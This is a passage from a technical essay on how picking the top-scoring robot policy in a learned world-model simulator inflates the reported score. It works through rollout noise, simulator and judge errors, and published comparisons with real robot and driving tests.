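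With a correlation of 0.5, the inflation for 50 equal checkpoints falls from 11 points to 7.8. When the true rates differ by the usual 5 points, inflation falls from 7.7 to 4.4 points and selection loss from 3.2 to 2.0, with no extra rollouts. The winner's score still includes the shared luck, which has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points here. This luck doesn't inflate the score on average, but it can push the reported number well off in either direction.

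Viakhirev and colleagues measured the effect of shared test questions on real scores. In one of their tests they compared eight configurations of a language model with 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning benchmark. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the winner's accuracy was about 3.5 points too high. When each answered 8 questions of its own, it was about 21.4 points too high. (These figures add the selection loss to the paper's measure, which compares the winner's score with the best candidate's true accuracy.)

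Most of that sixfold difference would not carry over to a robotics team. The shared design gave each configuration eight times as many questions, which alone cuts the noise by a factor of 2.8. That comparison is fair if questions are scarce and answers are easy to produce. In a learned simulator, the main constraint is usually the number of rollouts, and 5,000 rollouts give each of 50 checkpoints 100 attempts whether or not they share scenes. Sharing scenes therefore helps only if the checkpoints' errors are positively correlated, and in one of the nine sets of candidates that Viakhirev and colleagues tested, not all of them were.

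Neighbouring checkpoints that behave almost identically succeed and fail together if they start from the same scenes with the same random seeds. Fifty checkpoints that form five groups of near-copies then produce about as much inflation as five candidates, which is about 5.7 points instead of 11 if all are equally good. If the team instead draws new scenes and seeds for each checkpoint, the errors are independent however similar the checkpoints are, and the inflation comes close to the worst case of equally good candidates with independent noise. Even with common seeds, a small difference in the first movement can send two rollouts down different paths, which weakens the correlation over a long task.

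### Unequal numbers of rollouts

A candidate with fewer rollouts has a noisier score, so it is more likely to get an extreme one. Suppose all 50 checkpoints have a true success rate of 60 percent, but 10 of them get only 25 rollouts while the other 40 get 100. Those 10 are a fifth of the pool, yet one of them gets the highest score about three times in four. Rollout counts can easily end up unequal by accident, for example when a computing job stops early or the newest checkpoints have had less time in the queue.

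When candidates are scored on different numbers of rollouts, the inflation depends on which one wins. If one of two equally good checkpoints is scored on 100 rollouts and the other on 25, each wins about half the time. The winner's score is on average 1.7 points too high when the checkpoint with 100 rollouts wins and 7.0 points too high when the one with 25 wins, so a single correction for the winner would be wrong in both cases.

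### Repeated rounds

Developers usually pick a checkpoint, retrain from it or change the settings, and pick again. If each round uses new rollouts and the team reports only the last winner's score, only the last round's selection inflates it. If the team reports the highest score from any round, the selection is among the candidates from all rounds. With four rounds of 50 equally good checkpoints, the team is choosing among 200, and the inflation rises from 11.0 to about 13.5 points.

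Old scores are also a bad standard for new checkpoints. Suppose the first winner scored 71 percent but had a true success rate of 60 percent. A new checkpoint with a true success rate of 65 percent, tested on 100 rollouts, would beat that score only about one time in ten, so the team would usually reject a real improvement of 5 points.

Reusing the same test items adds to the inflation, because later candidates compete on items that already favoured the current winner. In the main experiment of *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, a language model repeatedly revised its instructions and kept whatever scored better. Its final score was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on new questions when it reused 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above when it reused 256. Most of the inflation came early, possibly because later revisions had to beat a version that already had a lucky score.

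In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the √(2 ln K) limit to their own selection rounds. These rounds selected edits to a language-model agent's harness, which is the prompts, tools and control code around the model. In each round, another model proposed two edits, and the researchers tested both on 48 travel-planning tasks and kept the better one if it passed fixed rules. One rollout is a run through all 48 tasks, and its score, from 0 to 1, has a standard deviation of 0.023.

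Each series of rounds tested between 10 and about 30 candidates in total. With one rollout per candidate, the limit on the inflation is 0.023 × √(2 ln 10) to 0.023 × √(2 ln 30), or about 0.05 to 0.06. This is more than 0.035, the smallest difference the team trusted. Averaging four rollouts halves the noise and lowers the limit to between 0.025 and 0.030. Three early series used only one rollout per candidate, so the team remeasured their starting and final harnesses before reporting any gains.

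The limit overstates the inflation expected in a single round, which chose between only two edits. With four rollouts per edit and normally distributed noise, luck in that choice should add less than 0.01. Tian and colleagues report three rounds with the smaller of their two main models in which the chosen harness scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323, but only 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when they ran it again. In the larger model's three accepted rounds, the original scores were 0.003 and 0.013 higher than the rerun scores and 0.016 lower, so the differences cancel out. The smaller model's three drops are too large for a choice between two candidates to explain on its own. The paper gives them as examples of the winner's curse, so they may not be typical of that model's ten accepted rounds, and scores of an unchanged harness also drifted by up to 0.05 from one night to another.

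An earlier series with the larger model had the problem that the 71 percent example suggests. One lucky evaluation set the standard too high, and the next eight edits all failed to meet it. After that, the team reran every accepted harness before judging the next edit.

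## Simulator errors that more rollouts do not average away

So far, the simulator in the running example has been right on average about every checkpoint, so a team could remove almost all of the inflation by running enough rollouts. Real learned simulators also make errors that depend on how a policy behaves, and new rollouts of that policy tend to repeat them.

Suppose two checkpoints each have a true success rate of 60 percent, but the simulator's errors add 5 points to the first one's score and subtract 5 from the second's. With 100 rollouts each, the first checkpoint gets the higher score about 93 percent of the time. With 10,000 rollouts each, it practically always does, and its score settles at 65 percent instead of 60 because extra rollouts reduce only the sampling noise.

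### Fifty checkpoints in a flawed simulator

In the running example, the true spread is 5 points and the rollout noise is 4.9 points with 100 rollouts per checkpoint. If each policy also has its own simulator error, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points and independent of how good the checkpoint is, the three variances add up to 25 + 24 + 25 = 74. The scores then have a standard deviation of 8.6 points, and the highest of the 50 scores is on average 60 + 2.25 × 8.6, or about 79.3 percent.

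On average, the 19.3-point lead again divides in proportion to the variances. Ability accounts for 25/74 of it, so the winner's true rate averages about 66.5 percent. The other 12.8 points are score inflation, with 6.3 from rollout noise and 6.5 from simulator error.

| Rollouts per checkpoint | Top score | Winner's true rate | Inflation from rollout noise | Inflation from simulator error | Selection loss |
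| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 79.3% | 66.5% | 6.3 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 76.3% | 67.8% | 0.7 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| Unlimited | 75.9% | 68.0% | 0 | 8.0 | 3.3 |

The inflation from simulator error rises as the team adds rollouts. Once luck no longer affects the scores, ability and simulator error each account for half of the winner's lead.

The last row nearly matches the result for a faultless simulator with 100 rollouts per checkpoint, where the winner's true rate was also 68.0 percent and the inflation was 7.7 points. The two results are close because rollout noise has a standard deviation of 5 points at 96 rollouts. No matter how many rollouts it runs, a team with this simulator cannot choose better than a team with a faultless one that runs 96 rollouts per checkpoint.

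The 5-point standard deviation of the simulator error is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If it were 10 points, the top score after unlimited rollouts would average about 85 percent and the winner's true rate about 65 percent. The remaining inflation would be about 20 points, 2.5 times as large as with a 5-point error.

### Why the winner is usually a checkpoint that the simulator overrates

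In this example the simulator error averages zero over the pool, so the simulator underrates as many checkpoints as it overrates. With 100 rollouts per checkpoint, it still overrates the winner more than nine times in ten. A checkpoint underrated by 5 points needs 5 more points of ability or luck to come first, so few do.

Ranking by simulated score can favor policies that benefit from the simulator's mistakes, even if none of them learned to exploit those mistakes. The team may have trained all 50 checkpoints on real recordings, but the checkpoints still behave differently, and some happen to behave in ways the simulator scores too highly. If the team had also trained the policies in the simulator it uses for ranking, the errors in their scores would probably be larger and no longer average zero, because each update rewards a higher simulated score even when the increase comes from a simulator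 mistake.

Rollout noise changes each time the team repeats the test, but the simulator's errors on a given pool of checkpoints stay the same. The 6.5 points are therefore an average over many pools. In any one pool, the winner's simulator error might be 12 points or −1, and the team could not find out which by repeating the test in the same simulator.

### A flaw that few checkpoints trigger

Very large errors are extremely rare under a bell curve, but they may be more common in a simulator. Suppose the simulator's scores are correct on average for 98 percent of checkpoints, but the other 2 percent trigger a flaw that adds 20 points to their scores. For example, the simulator might attach an object to the gripper whenever the fingers close at an unusual angle.

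A pool of K checkpoints contains at least one of these with probability 1 − 0.98^K. The table below combines this with the usual spread of ability and 100 rollouts per checkpoint, and leaves out all other simulator error.

| Checkpoints | Pool contains an affected one | An affected one wins | Top score | Winner's true rate | Winner's true rate without the flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
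| 10 | 18% | 16% | 72.6% | 64.8% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 64% | 51% | 80.3% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| 200 | 98% | 86% | 86.9% | 64.9% | 69.8% |

Without the flaw, going from 10 checkpoints to 200 would improve the winner by more than 4 points. With the flaw, the winner does not improve, even though the top score rises by 14 points. The advice that extra candidates do no harm if they are as good as the first ones therefore holds only when the simulator has no flaws of this kind.

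Adding rollouts makes the choice worse here. If exactly one of 50 checkpoints triggers the flaw, that checkpoint ranks first about 71 percent of the time with 100 rollouts each and 94 percent of the time with unlimited rollouts. The rate rises because unlimited rollouts remove the sampling noise that sometimes ranks another checkpoint higher.

The team would not see how large the inflation is from the usual summary statistics. The simulator error has a standard deviation of only 2.8 points over the pool. Assuming a bell curve, the team would estimate that this error adds 2.3 points of inflation in a pool of 50, but it actually adds 9.7 points.

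Beyond some point, a higher score can even predict a lower true rate. In this example, a checkpoint that scores 75 percent has a 14 percent chance of being affected, and its true rate averages 66.3 percent. A checkpoint that scores 85 percent has a 90 percent chance of being affected, and its true rate averages 63.5 percent.

### When the errors have heavier tails than ability

A distribution has heavy tails if very large values, though rare, are much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose ability follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, but simulator error has heavy tails, so that doubling the size of an error makes it only eight times rarer. Ignoring rollout noise, a checkpoint that scores 30 points above the pool's average could be 15 points better than average with a simulator error of 15 points, or it could be average with an error of 30 points.

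The first explanation requires a checkpoint three standard deviations above average, and only about one in 740 is that good. The second requires an error eight times as rare as the error in the first. Dividing 740 by eight makes the second explanation roughly 90 times as likely. If the errors followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation as ability, a moderately high ability combined with a moderately large error would be far more likely than an extreme value of either one, and on average half of the 30 points would be real.

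In theory, therefore, if error is heavy-tailed and independent of ability, the winner's score keeps rising as the team adds candidates, while its true rate first improves and then falls back toward the pool's average. If error and ability both follow bell curves, the winner's true rate keeps rising, but more slowly than its score. If ability has the heavier tail, as in a pool with a few outstanding checkpoints among many mediocre ones, the top scorers are mostly as good as their scores suggest.

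Success rates cannot exceed 100 percent, which limits how large an error can get. But if the true rates in a pool mostly lie within 10 points of each other, an error of 20 or 30 points is enough to decide which policy is chosen.

It is hard to tell from published tests whether learned simulators have such tails, because the tests compare few policies. The comparisons discussed below involve at most eight at a time. If a flaw affects one checkpoint in 50, a random set of eight will include no affected checkpoints about 85 percent of the time.

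### Errors that shrink every difference

The most common complaint about learned simulators is that they show success where the real attempt would fail. How much this matters to a ranking depends on which failures they change. Write p for a policy's true success rate, f for the share of its failures that the simulator and judge report as successes, and m for the share of its successes that they report as failures. Leaving rollout noise aside,

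score = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f = f + (1 − f − m) × p

If f and m are the same for every policy and add up to less than 1, a better policy still scores higher. The simulator multiplies each policy's true success rate by 1 − f − m and then adds f, so the differences between policies shrink by that same factor. For example, if it turns half of all failures into successes and makes no other mistakes, policies with true success rates of 50 and 70 percent score 75 and 85 percent. By the definitions used so far, most of that error is shared bias, and the rest is policy-specific error that favours the weaker policy without changing the order.

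Uniform shrinkage still makes the choice worse when rollouts are limited. In the running example, it would reduce the true spread of 5 points to 2.5 points in the scores, with about 4 points of rollout noise. The top score would average 90.6 percent, while the winner's true rate would average 66.0 percent, down from 68.0 percent with a faultless simulator. More rollouts would fix the choice, because the best checkpoint has the highest expected score, but they would not bring the winner's reported score any closer to its true rate.

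The ranking changes when f and m vary between policies. For example, the simulator might turn most missed grasps into successes but correctly show a robot reaching for the wrong object. A policy that fails mainly by missing grasps would then outscore an equally good policy that fails mainly by choosing the wrong object.

### Failures that come out as successes

*MiraBench* tests whether a video model predicts failure when a robot's actions should fail. It takes successful robot episodes, keeps the first image, and changes the actions in one of six ways that should make the task fail, such as loosening the grip or opening the gripper too early. A model's score is the share of cases in which its video shows the failure, according to automated judges that the researchers checked against human annotations.

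The 12 model configurations preserved between 12.8 and 87.2 percent of the failures. Some take instructions as text, but a simulator for ranking policies has to accept raw robot commands, and the six configurations that do preserved only 13 to 49 percent. Further training on recordings from one humanoid robot raised the smaller DreamDojo model's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 14 to 92 percent, but lowered the share of failures it preserved from 48.7 to 23.1 percent. The 48.7 percent is less impressive than it looks, because a model that rarely shows a completed task will preserve many failures by default.

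These percentages are not estimates of f. The larger DreamDojo model completed only 18 percent of tasks when given good actions, yet it preserved just 12.8 percent of the failures. It is unlikely to have shown clean successes in the other 87 percent, so the failures counted as not preserved probably include videos that look much the same whether the actions are good or bad. The benchmark shows that the error is large, but because it doesn't score any policies, it doesn't show how much of that error all policies would share.

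Changed actions can also succeed. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same six kinds of change at several strengths and executed the results in LIBERO, a conventional simulator. On the LIBERO-Goal tasks, 1,196 of 1,680 changed sequences still succeeded. The strengths may differ from those in *MiraBench*, but the result is a good reason to check outcomes by executing the actions.

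Xu and colleagues then tested Cosmos Policy, a model that proposes actions and predicts a value, a number that should be high when the actions will succeed. They counted a value above 0.5 as a prediction of success. No one judged a video in this test. The last column of the table gives the probability that a random successful attempt gets a higher value than a random failed one, so 0.5 in that column is no better than chance.

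| LIBERO task group | Failures rated as successes | Successes rated as failures | Probability of ordering a pair correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | 79% | 31% | 0.50 |
| Spatial | 66% | 37% | 0.52 |
| Object | 55% | 57% | 0.46 |
| LIBERO-10 | 3% | 99.7% | 0.48 |
| Average | 50% | 56% | 0.49 |

The model mistakes failures for successes least often on LIBERO-10, because it predicts failure there almost every time, including for 99.7 percent of the successes. On all four groups, the values carry practically no information about the outcome.

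Under this formula, with the rates for LIBERO-Goal, a policy that succeeds 90 percent of the time would score about 70 percent, and one that succeeds 30 percent of the time would score about 76 percent. The worse policy would score higher because f and m, which are the same for both policies, add up to slightly more than 1. This calculation assumes that the error rates for these altered recordings would also hold for whole policies, and Xu and colleagues did not test policy rankings.

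### Errors that differ between policies

Studies that score several policies in both a learned simulator and a reference environment provide better evidence. One is a 2025 preprint by Quevedo and colleagues, which later appeared at ICLR 2026 as *WorldGym*. The opposite errors described earlier for OpenVLA with and without added noise were consistent. The simulator underestimated the intact policy on all four groups of LIBERO tasks, by 16 to 31 points, and overestimated the noisy one at all three noise levels. The noisy versions had true success rates of 9, 6 and 0 percent, but the simulator gave them 50, 28 and 12 percent.

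The simulator ranks the three noisy versions correctly but exaggerates the gaps between them. Its ranking becomes less reliable when a pool mixes familiar and unfamiliar behaviour. Constant rates f and m cannot easily explain why the intact policy did not score clearly above the least noisy version. This error is policy-specific, and selection would tend to favour checkpoints that behave unlike anything in the simulator's training data, because they may score higher for that reason alone. However, random noise is an artificial way to make actions unfamiliar, and new checkpoints from an ordinary training run would usually stay much closer to the recorded behaviour.

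*DreamTrue* compared two learned simulators with RoboTwin, a conventional simulator of two-armed robots. Four policies each attempted three tasks in RoboTwin with both plain and randomized surface textures, giving 24 combinations of ten episodes each. The learned simulators then generated videos from the recorded actions, and people judged the outcomes without knowing which simulator or policy they were watching.

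The baseline, an openly available simulator called Ctrl-World, turned 26 of 144 failures into successes and 13 of 96 successes into failures. Its success rates were 5.4 points too high on average, and the typical error for a single combination was 12.9 points in either direction. Reordering comes from the scatter around the fitted line mentioned earlier. The line itself puts weak policies about 9 points too high and perfect ones about right, which would keep the policies in the same order.

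Most of that scatter could be chance. If Ctrl-World's errors had been spread randomly across episodes, regardless of policy or task, groups of ten episodes would still show an average error of about 11 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence of a shared upward bias but only weak evidence of lasting differences in error between policies. It may also miss some of those differences, because the policies never received the generated images and so could not react to the simulator's mistakes.

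In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang and colleagues did let the policies react. They ran five policies on 20 RoboTwin tasks, with 50 episodes per policy and task, and repeated the episodes from the same starting images in seven learned simulators. For each simulator and task, they calculated the correlation between the policies' simulated and reference success rates. Averaged over tasks, the correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.60 across the simulators. When they ran the reference simulator a second time, the correlation was 0.94.

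This is the clearest evidence of policy-specific error among these studies. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change a correlation, and neither does shrinking all differences by the same factor, unless they become too small to distinguish from noise. Rollout noise alone lowers the correlation only slightly, as the 0.94 shows. Ctrl-World reached only 0.17 here, against 0.86 in the *DreamTrue* comparison. That comparison used replayed actions and different training. It also mixed tasks of different difficulty, so a simulator could do well in it by predicting which tasks are hard. A team choosing a policy needs the within-task comparison. Some of these errors would cancel in a score averaged over 20 tasks, so the ranking of overall scores could be more accurate than the single-task figures suggest.

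The failures also occurred at different stages. On one task that involves ranking blocks by size, the policy FastWAM failed in 66 percent of reference episodes while grasping the small block and in 16 percent while placing a block. In one learned simulator, these figures were 6 and 46 percent. If a simulator makes one stage of a task too easy and another too hard, the effect on a policy's score depends on where that policy is weak.

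Zhang and colleagues also looked for small scene changes, such as moving an object to a neighbouring position, that changed a policy's reference success rate by at least 30 percentage points. They chose 60 such changes, then remeasured the reference rates with new random seeds and ran the same policies in the seven learned simulators. In 400 of the 420 comparisons (95.2 percent), the learned simulator understated the change in success rate. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut a policy's reference success rate from 100 percent to zero. Four of the seven simulators predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 points.

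Because the researchers had picked pairs with large changes, even a simulator with purely random errors would understate most of those changes. The new measurements rule out the simplest version of this problem, in which the reference changes were large by chance. The result is still stronger evidence that the simulator is insensitive to the scene than that it is optimistic. The comparison also holds the policy fixed, so it does not directly measure how errors differ between policies, but it suggests how they could. If one policy fails when a bottle is turned and another does not, a simulator that barely responds to the turn will make the fragile policy look nearly as good as the robust one.

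### Errors from the judge

A judge that reports too many successes has the same effect as a simulator that generates too many, and the formula covers both. If the judge counts the same share of every policy's failures as successes, the scores rise and move closer together, but the ranking doesn't change. A judge can also miss successes, and if it misses the same share for every policy, the best policies' scores drop the most. When Quevedo and colleagues tested GPT-4o on genuine recordings, it recognized about 95 percent of the successes from LIBERO and 81 percent of those from a real robot, and it rarely labeled a failure as a success.

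Generated videos are harder to judge, and the judge's instructions affect the results. In RoboWorld, Jeon and colleagues show the judge two fixed camera views and one from the robot's wrist, where the simulator makes more mistakes. The judge may use the wrist view to spot simulator errors but not to decide whether the task succeeded. Without this restriction, the rank correlation of eight policies with a real-world leaderboard fell from 0.97 to 0.86. Moving one policy three places in a perfect ranking would also give a correlation of about 0.86. The videos were the same, so the drop came from policy-specific error in the judging. Replacing GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge also changed the scores somewhat, but the order of the policies stayed largely the same.

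RoboWorld's scoring rule introduces a small winner's curse. The judge scores the two halves of each rollout separately, skipping the second if the policy succeeds in the first, and the higher score counts. If the judge sometimes gives too many points, a rollout with both halves scored has two chances to benefit. The rule raises the scores of all policies, but by more for those whose halves are close in quality.

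### How far repairs have got

Researchers have tried to repair these errors mainly by training the models on more failures. Xu and colleagues took successful demonstrations, changed the actions from a chosen moment onward, and executed the altered sequences. They then trained the model further on both the failures and the sequences that still succeeded. Because the actions before the chosen moment were the same as in the original demonstration, the model could learn the effect of the change.

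On LIBERO-Goal, Cosmos Policy now rated 30 percent of failures as successes, compared with 80 percent after the same amount of extra training on ordinary data. Across four separate training runs, this share ranged from 30 to 43 percent. The probability of rating a success above a failure rose from 0.50 to 0.74, but the share of successes rated as failures also rose, from 31 to 38 percent. By the formula, policies with true success rates of 90 and 30 percent would now score about 59 and 40 percent, which is the right order but only a third of the true gap. The improvement carried over partly to two other task groups but not to LIBERO-10, where the probability of rating a success above a failure stayed at 0.49.

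With equal numbers of failures in the training data, training on the altered demonstrations separated the average values of successes and failures by 0.124, while training on fresh failures from the policy itself separated them by only 0.014. The fresh failures mostly lowered the values of good and bad actions alike. This reduces optimism but does little to improve a ranking, because it mainly changes a bias that the ranked options share.

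Xu and colleagues also repaired Ctrl-World for a real robot arm that picks up and places a cup. They compared the end of each generated video with recordings of a success and a failure. Of the videos generated from 30 action sequences that failed on the real robot, 27 resembled the success more closely after training on successes alone, and 10 did after the repair. Human raters saw fewer successes than this automatic measure counted: in the first half of the test, they saw a success in 8 of 15 videos before the repair and in none after it, compared with 13 and 6 for the automatic measure. The repair for the cup did not help when the robot had to pick up a cube.

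*DreamTrue* trains its simulator on altered actions without having to execute them. It uses scores from a second model, which was trained on human annotations of visible mistakes, such as an object that rises although the gripper missed it. The share of videos with implausible contact between robot and object fell from 48 to 6 percent. In the comparison of four policies, the simulator showed 12 failures as successes, compared with 26 for Ctrl-World, and its average bias was only 0.4 points. The typical error for a combination of ten episodes fell to 7.1 points, which is no more than randomly scattered mistakes would produce at the simulator's error rate. Four policies and 240 replayed episodes are too few to tell whether the simulator still makes a large error on an occasional unusual policy.

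Ma and colleagues report that GigaWorld-1 agrees with real outcomes 14.9 percent better than competing models. They attribute a model's reliability as an evaluator mainly to following the robot's actions faithfully over long rollouts, and less to realistic images. In their benchmark, annotators score each simulated episode from 0 to 3, giving at least 2 if its outcome matches the real one. A false success and a false failure of equal visual quality get the same score, so a better average could come from a smaller bias shared by all policies, smaller differences in bias between policies, or both.

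How much a repair helps depends on which kind of error it reduces. In the running example, halving the standard deviation of the policy-specific error to 2.5 points would cut the inflation that remains after unlimited rollouts from 8 points to 2.5, and the selection loss from 3.3 points to 1.2. A repair that lowered every checkpoint's score by the same 10 points would change neither.

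## What agreement with real trials says about the top-ranked policy

Developers usually check a learned simulator by testing a few policies both in it and on real robots and comparing the results. Several such checks have produced correlations of 0.9 or more. These correlations are good evidence that a simulator can tell strong policies from weak ones, but much weaker evidence that it can pick the best of 50 similar checkpoints. They also don't show how far the winner's score is from its true success rate.

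### Five measures of agreement

Policies A, B and C from the earlier example have true success rates of 70, 69 and 50 percent and simulator scores of 78, 81 and 60. The Pearson correlation, r, measures how close the three points lie to a straight line when simulator scores are plotted against true rates. It is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, whatever its slope or height. Here r is 0.98 even though the simulator wrongly ranks B above A, because the differences between A and B are small compared with their distance from C.

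The Spearman (rank) correlation applies the same calculation to the policies' ranks. It is 0.5 here because a swap in rank counts the same whether the two policies differ by 1 point or 30.

Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) counts a swap by its size. For policies i and j with real success rates R(i) and R(j),

violation(i, j) = |R(i) − R(j)| if the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise

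MMRV = the average, over all policies i, of the largest violation(i, j)

The simulator ranks only A and B in the wrong order, and they are 1 point apart. The largest violation is 1 point for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, so their mean, the MMRV, is 0.67 points, or 0.0067 on a scale from 0 to 1. If B and C exchanged their simulator scores, C would come first and the MMRV would rise to 19.7 points.

The top-K hit rate is the share of tests in which the truly best policy has one of the K highest simulator scores. The example is a miss for K = 1 and a hit for K = 2. Normalized regret is the selection loss divided by the gap between the best and worst policies, which is 1/20, or 0.05, in the example.

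Only the top-1 hit rate and the regret specifically evaluate the policy that the team would choose. The other three measures depend on the whole pool, so they can look good when the choice is bad. If the simulator picks the wrong policy, both that policy and the best one have a violation at least as large as the selection loss. MMRV averages the violations over all N policies, so the selection loss can be as large as N × MMRV / 2. In a pool of 50, even an MMRV as low as 0.01 is compatible with a loss of up to 25 points.

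Two simulators can also have nearly the same r and very different MMRVs. Tseng, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Policy Evaluation with Video World Models*, tested policies on a cube-lifting task in a learned simulator and in a conventional one that served as the reference. When the learned simulator's training data included rollouts of other policies, r was 0.88 and the MMRV was 0.015. Without those rollouts, r was still 0.86, but the MMRV rose to 0.222.

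None of the five measures captures the error in the winner's score, which is the quantity a customer would care about. If B's score rose from 81 to 95, its error would grow from 12 points to 26, while the ranking, hit rates, MMRV and regret would stay the same and r would fall only to 0.85. Lee, Agarwal and Suh (2026) found a real case of this kind in *Beckmann World Models*, which compared simulators on seven checkpoints of a policy that pushes a T-shaped block into place, with 300 paired trials per checkpoint. Two of the simulators had almost identical correlations with the reference, 0.928 and 0.926, but one had an average score error of 0.010 and the other 0.020, on a scale from 0 to 1.

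### Comparisons with real robots

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* uses more than 1,600 real trials of eight checkpoints across five tasks. The accurate ranking and low scores described earlier come from the ordinary scenes, where the simulator's scores also rose roughly in line with the real success rates. Each checkpoint's real success rate came from 80 combinations of scene and instruction and has a standard error of up to 5.6 percentage points, so the real trials could not reliably rank two checkpoints that were 5 points apart.

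When a simulator scores policies too low, the winner's inflated score can go unnoticed until the scores are corrected. If the simulator underrates the whole pool by 15 points on average but the winner by only 10, adding 15 points to every score will overstate the winner by 5.

The highest correlation comes from RoboWorld. Jeon and colleagues ran eight openly available policies in their simulator, with about 520 rollouts each, and compared the scores with RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real trials. The correlation was r = 0.989, and the rank correlation was 0.970. Swapping two neighbours in a list of eight would give a rank correlation of 0.976, so the two rankings are nearly the same. But if the swap were between first and second place, the top-1 hit rate would be zero. The rank correlation fell to 0.922 when the judge could answer only yes or no, and agreement improved with more trials.

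*Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*, a paper by Jeon, Ye and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reports the same two correlations for eight policies and 4,188 rollouts, two more than RoboWorld. It calls the system WorldArena but describes the same training method and leaderboard, so the two papers are evidently the same work and should count as one result.

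*dWorldEval* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of about 0.9 between simulated and actual success rates. The simulator predicts a task-progress score with each future image and counts a rollout as a success if the score reaches 1, so it needs no separate judge. Li and colleagues tested it on checkpoints from different stages of one policy's training in LIBERO, on policies with different architectures in RoboTwin, and on five tasks with a real two-armed robot. When they removed the simulator's memory of earlier frames, scenes drifted over long rollouts and real successes began to look like failures, which weakened the correlation. They also presented the system at ICML 2026 as *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model*.

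*POLARIS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues) tested another group's learned simulator and got a much worse result. The study compared several ways of predicting how five policies would do in six real environments, with 20 real trials for each policy in each environment, or 600 in all. Its own system reconstructs a room from a short video scan and uses a conventional physics engine to move the objects, so it is not a learned world model in the sense used here. That system's correlation with the real results averaged 0.83. The study also ran the policies in the learned simulator Ctrl-World and had people score the videos. Objects often behaved implausibly on contact, and the MMRV was 0.23, which means that each policy's worst misranking involved, on average, a real gap of 23 points on the study's progress scale.

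That test was harder than most because the scenes were varied and the team had no part in building Ctrl-World. But it included only five policies, and it doesn't show how the newer simulators would have done. Jain and colleagues note that their own system still matches absolute performance poorly, and that one policy loses more performance than the others when it moves from real images to reconstructed ones, which is a policy-specific error.

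### Comparisons for driving

Few published studies compare simulator rankings with real road tests. The best comparison is in *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), which describes running six versions of a driving policy in a closed-loop simulator, where each action changes what the policy sees next. The six versions ranked in the same order in the simulator as in real-vehicle tests. The correlation was −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for braking too late, presumably negative because higher simulator scores go with fewer faults on the road.

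These results concern particular dangerous behaviours, which are harder to predict than an average driving score. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) argues that rare events should be reported separately because average city driving is a weak test. It also holds that researchers must demonstrate, rather than assume, that a driving simulator agrees with real driving.

Other recent driving studies test something narrower. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) runs planners, the programs that choose a car's path, inside a learned simulator. Given simulated versions of real camera frames, a planner made the same go-or-stop decision as with the originals in 99.0 percent of frames, and its planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 15 centimetres. This shows that the planner responds to the simulated images much as it does to real ones, but not that simulated drives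 end as real ones would, because the simulator itself serves as the reference for outcomes. Small disagreements can also add up. The planner makes a new plan every 0.53 seconds, or about 19 times in ten seconds. If each plan had an independent 1 percent chance of a different go-or-stop decision, about one in six ten-second drives would contain at least one such difference.

*Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open driver-assistance system openpilot, tests policies in simulators that reconstruct recorded streets. It doesn't compare the results with real driving, but it is unusually explicit about how large a difference between policies must be to count. On one test, retraining the same policy with different random seeds produced scores with a standard deviation of 0.009. The study treats a difference between two policies as real only if it exceeds 0.034, or 0.020 when each policy has three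 training runs. Under the 0.034 threshold, a pool of checkpoints with scores all within 0.03 of each other would have no identifiable winner.

### How much a handful of policies can establish

A correlation from eight policies is itself a noisy estimate. The usual way to find its uncertainty, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, converts r to

z = ½ × ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(N − 3) for N policies. For r = 0.9 and N = 8, z is 1.47 with a standard error of 0.45. A 95 percent interval for z runs from 0.60 to 2.35. Converted back, the correlation could be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.98.

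| Comparison | Policies | r (ignoring sign) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jeon and colleagues, against RoboArena | 8 | 0.989 | 0.94 to 0.998 |
| Lee and colleagues, against a conventional simulator | 7 | 0.928 | 0.58 to 0.99 |
| *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0*, hazardous lane changes | 6 | 0.88 | 0.24 to 0.99 |
| Jain and colleagues, against RoboArena | 4 | 0.98 | 0.33 to more than 0.99 |

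The RoboWorld result is strong even after this allowance. The others are consistent with either an excellent or a mediocre simulator. Tseng and colleagues compared three policies in their real-robot test, so N − 3 is zero and the formula gives no interval.

These intervals treat the policies as a random sample from a larger group, but researchers usually test the policies they can get. Jain and colleagues instead compute their published intervals by repeatedly resampling the rollouts of the same five policies. Their intervals therefore account for chance variation in the trials, but not for how agreement might differ with another five policies.

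Published correlations can also suffer from a winner's curse. A developer who tries several versions of a simulator or judge and reports the one that agrees best with the real results will tend to overstate its correlation. If ten simulators all had a true correlation of 0.9 and each was tested on a different set of eight policies, the highest measured correlation would typically be about 0.97. Testing all ten on the same eight policies would reduce this effect.

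### Wide pools and narrow pools

Correlation depends on how much the policies differ as well as on how accurate the simulator is. If the simulator's errors are unrelated to ability, then

r = (spread of true rates) / √(spread of true rates² + simulator error² + rollout noise²)

with each quantity expressed as a standard deviation. The next table uses the errors from the running example, 5 points of policy-specific simulator error and 4.9 points of rollout noise, and changes only the pool.

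| Spread of true rates | r with the true rates | r with rates measured in 20 real trials each | Share of the winner's lead that is real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 points | 0.94 | 0.83 | 89% |
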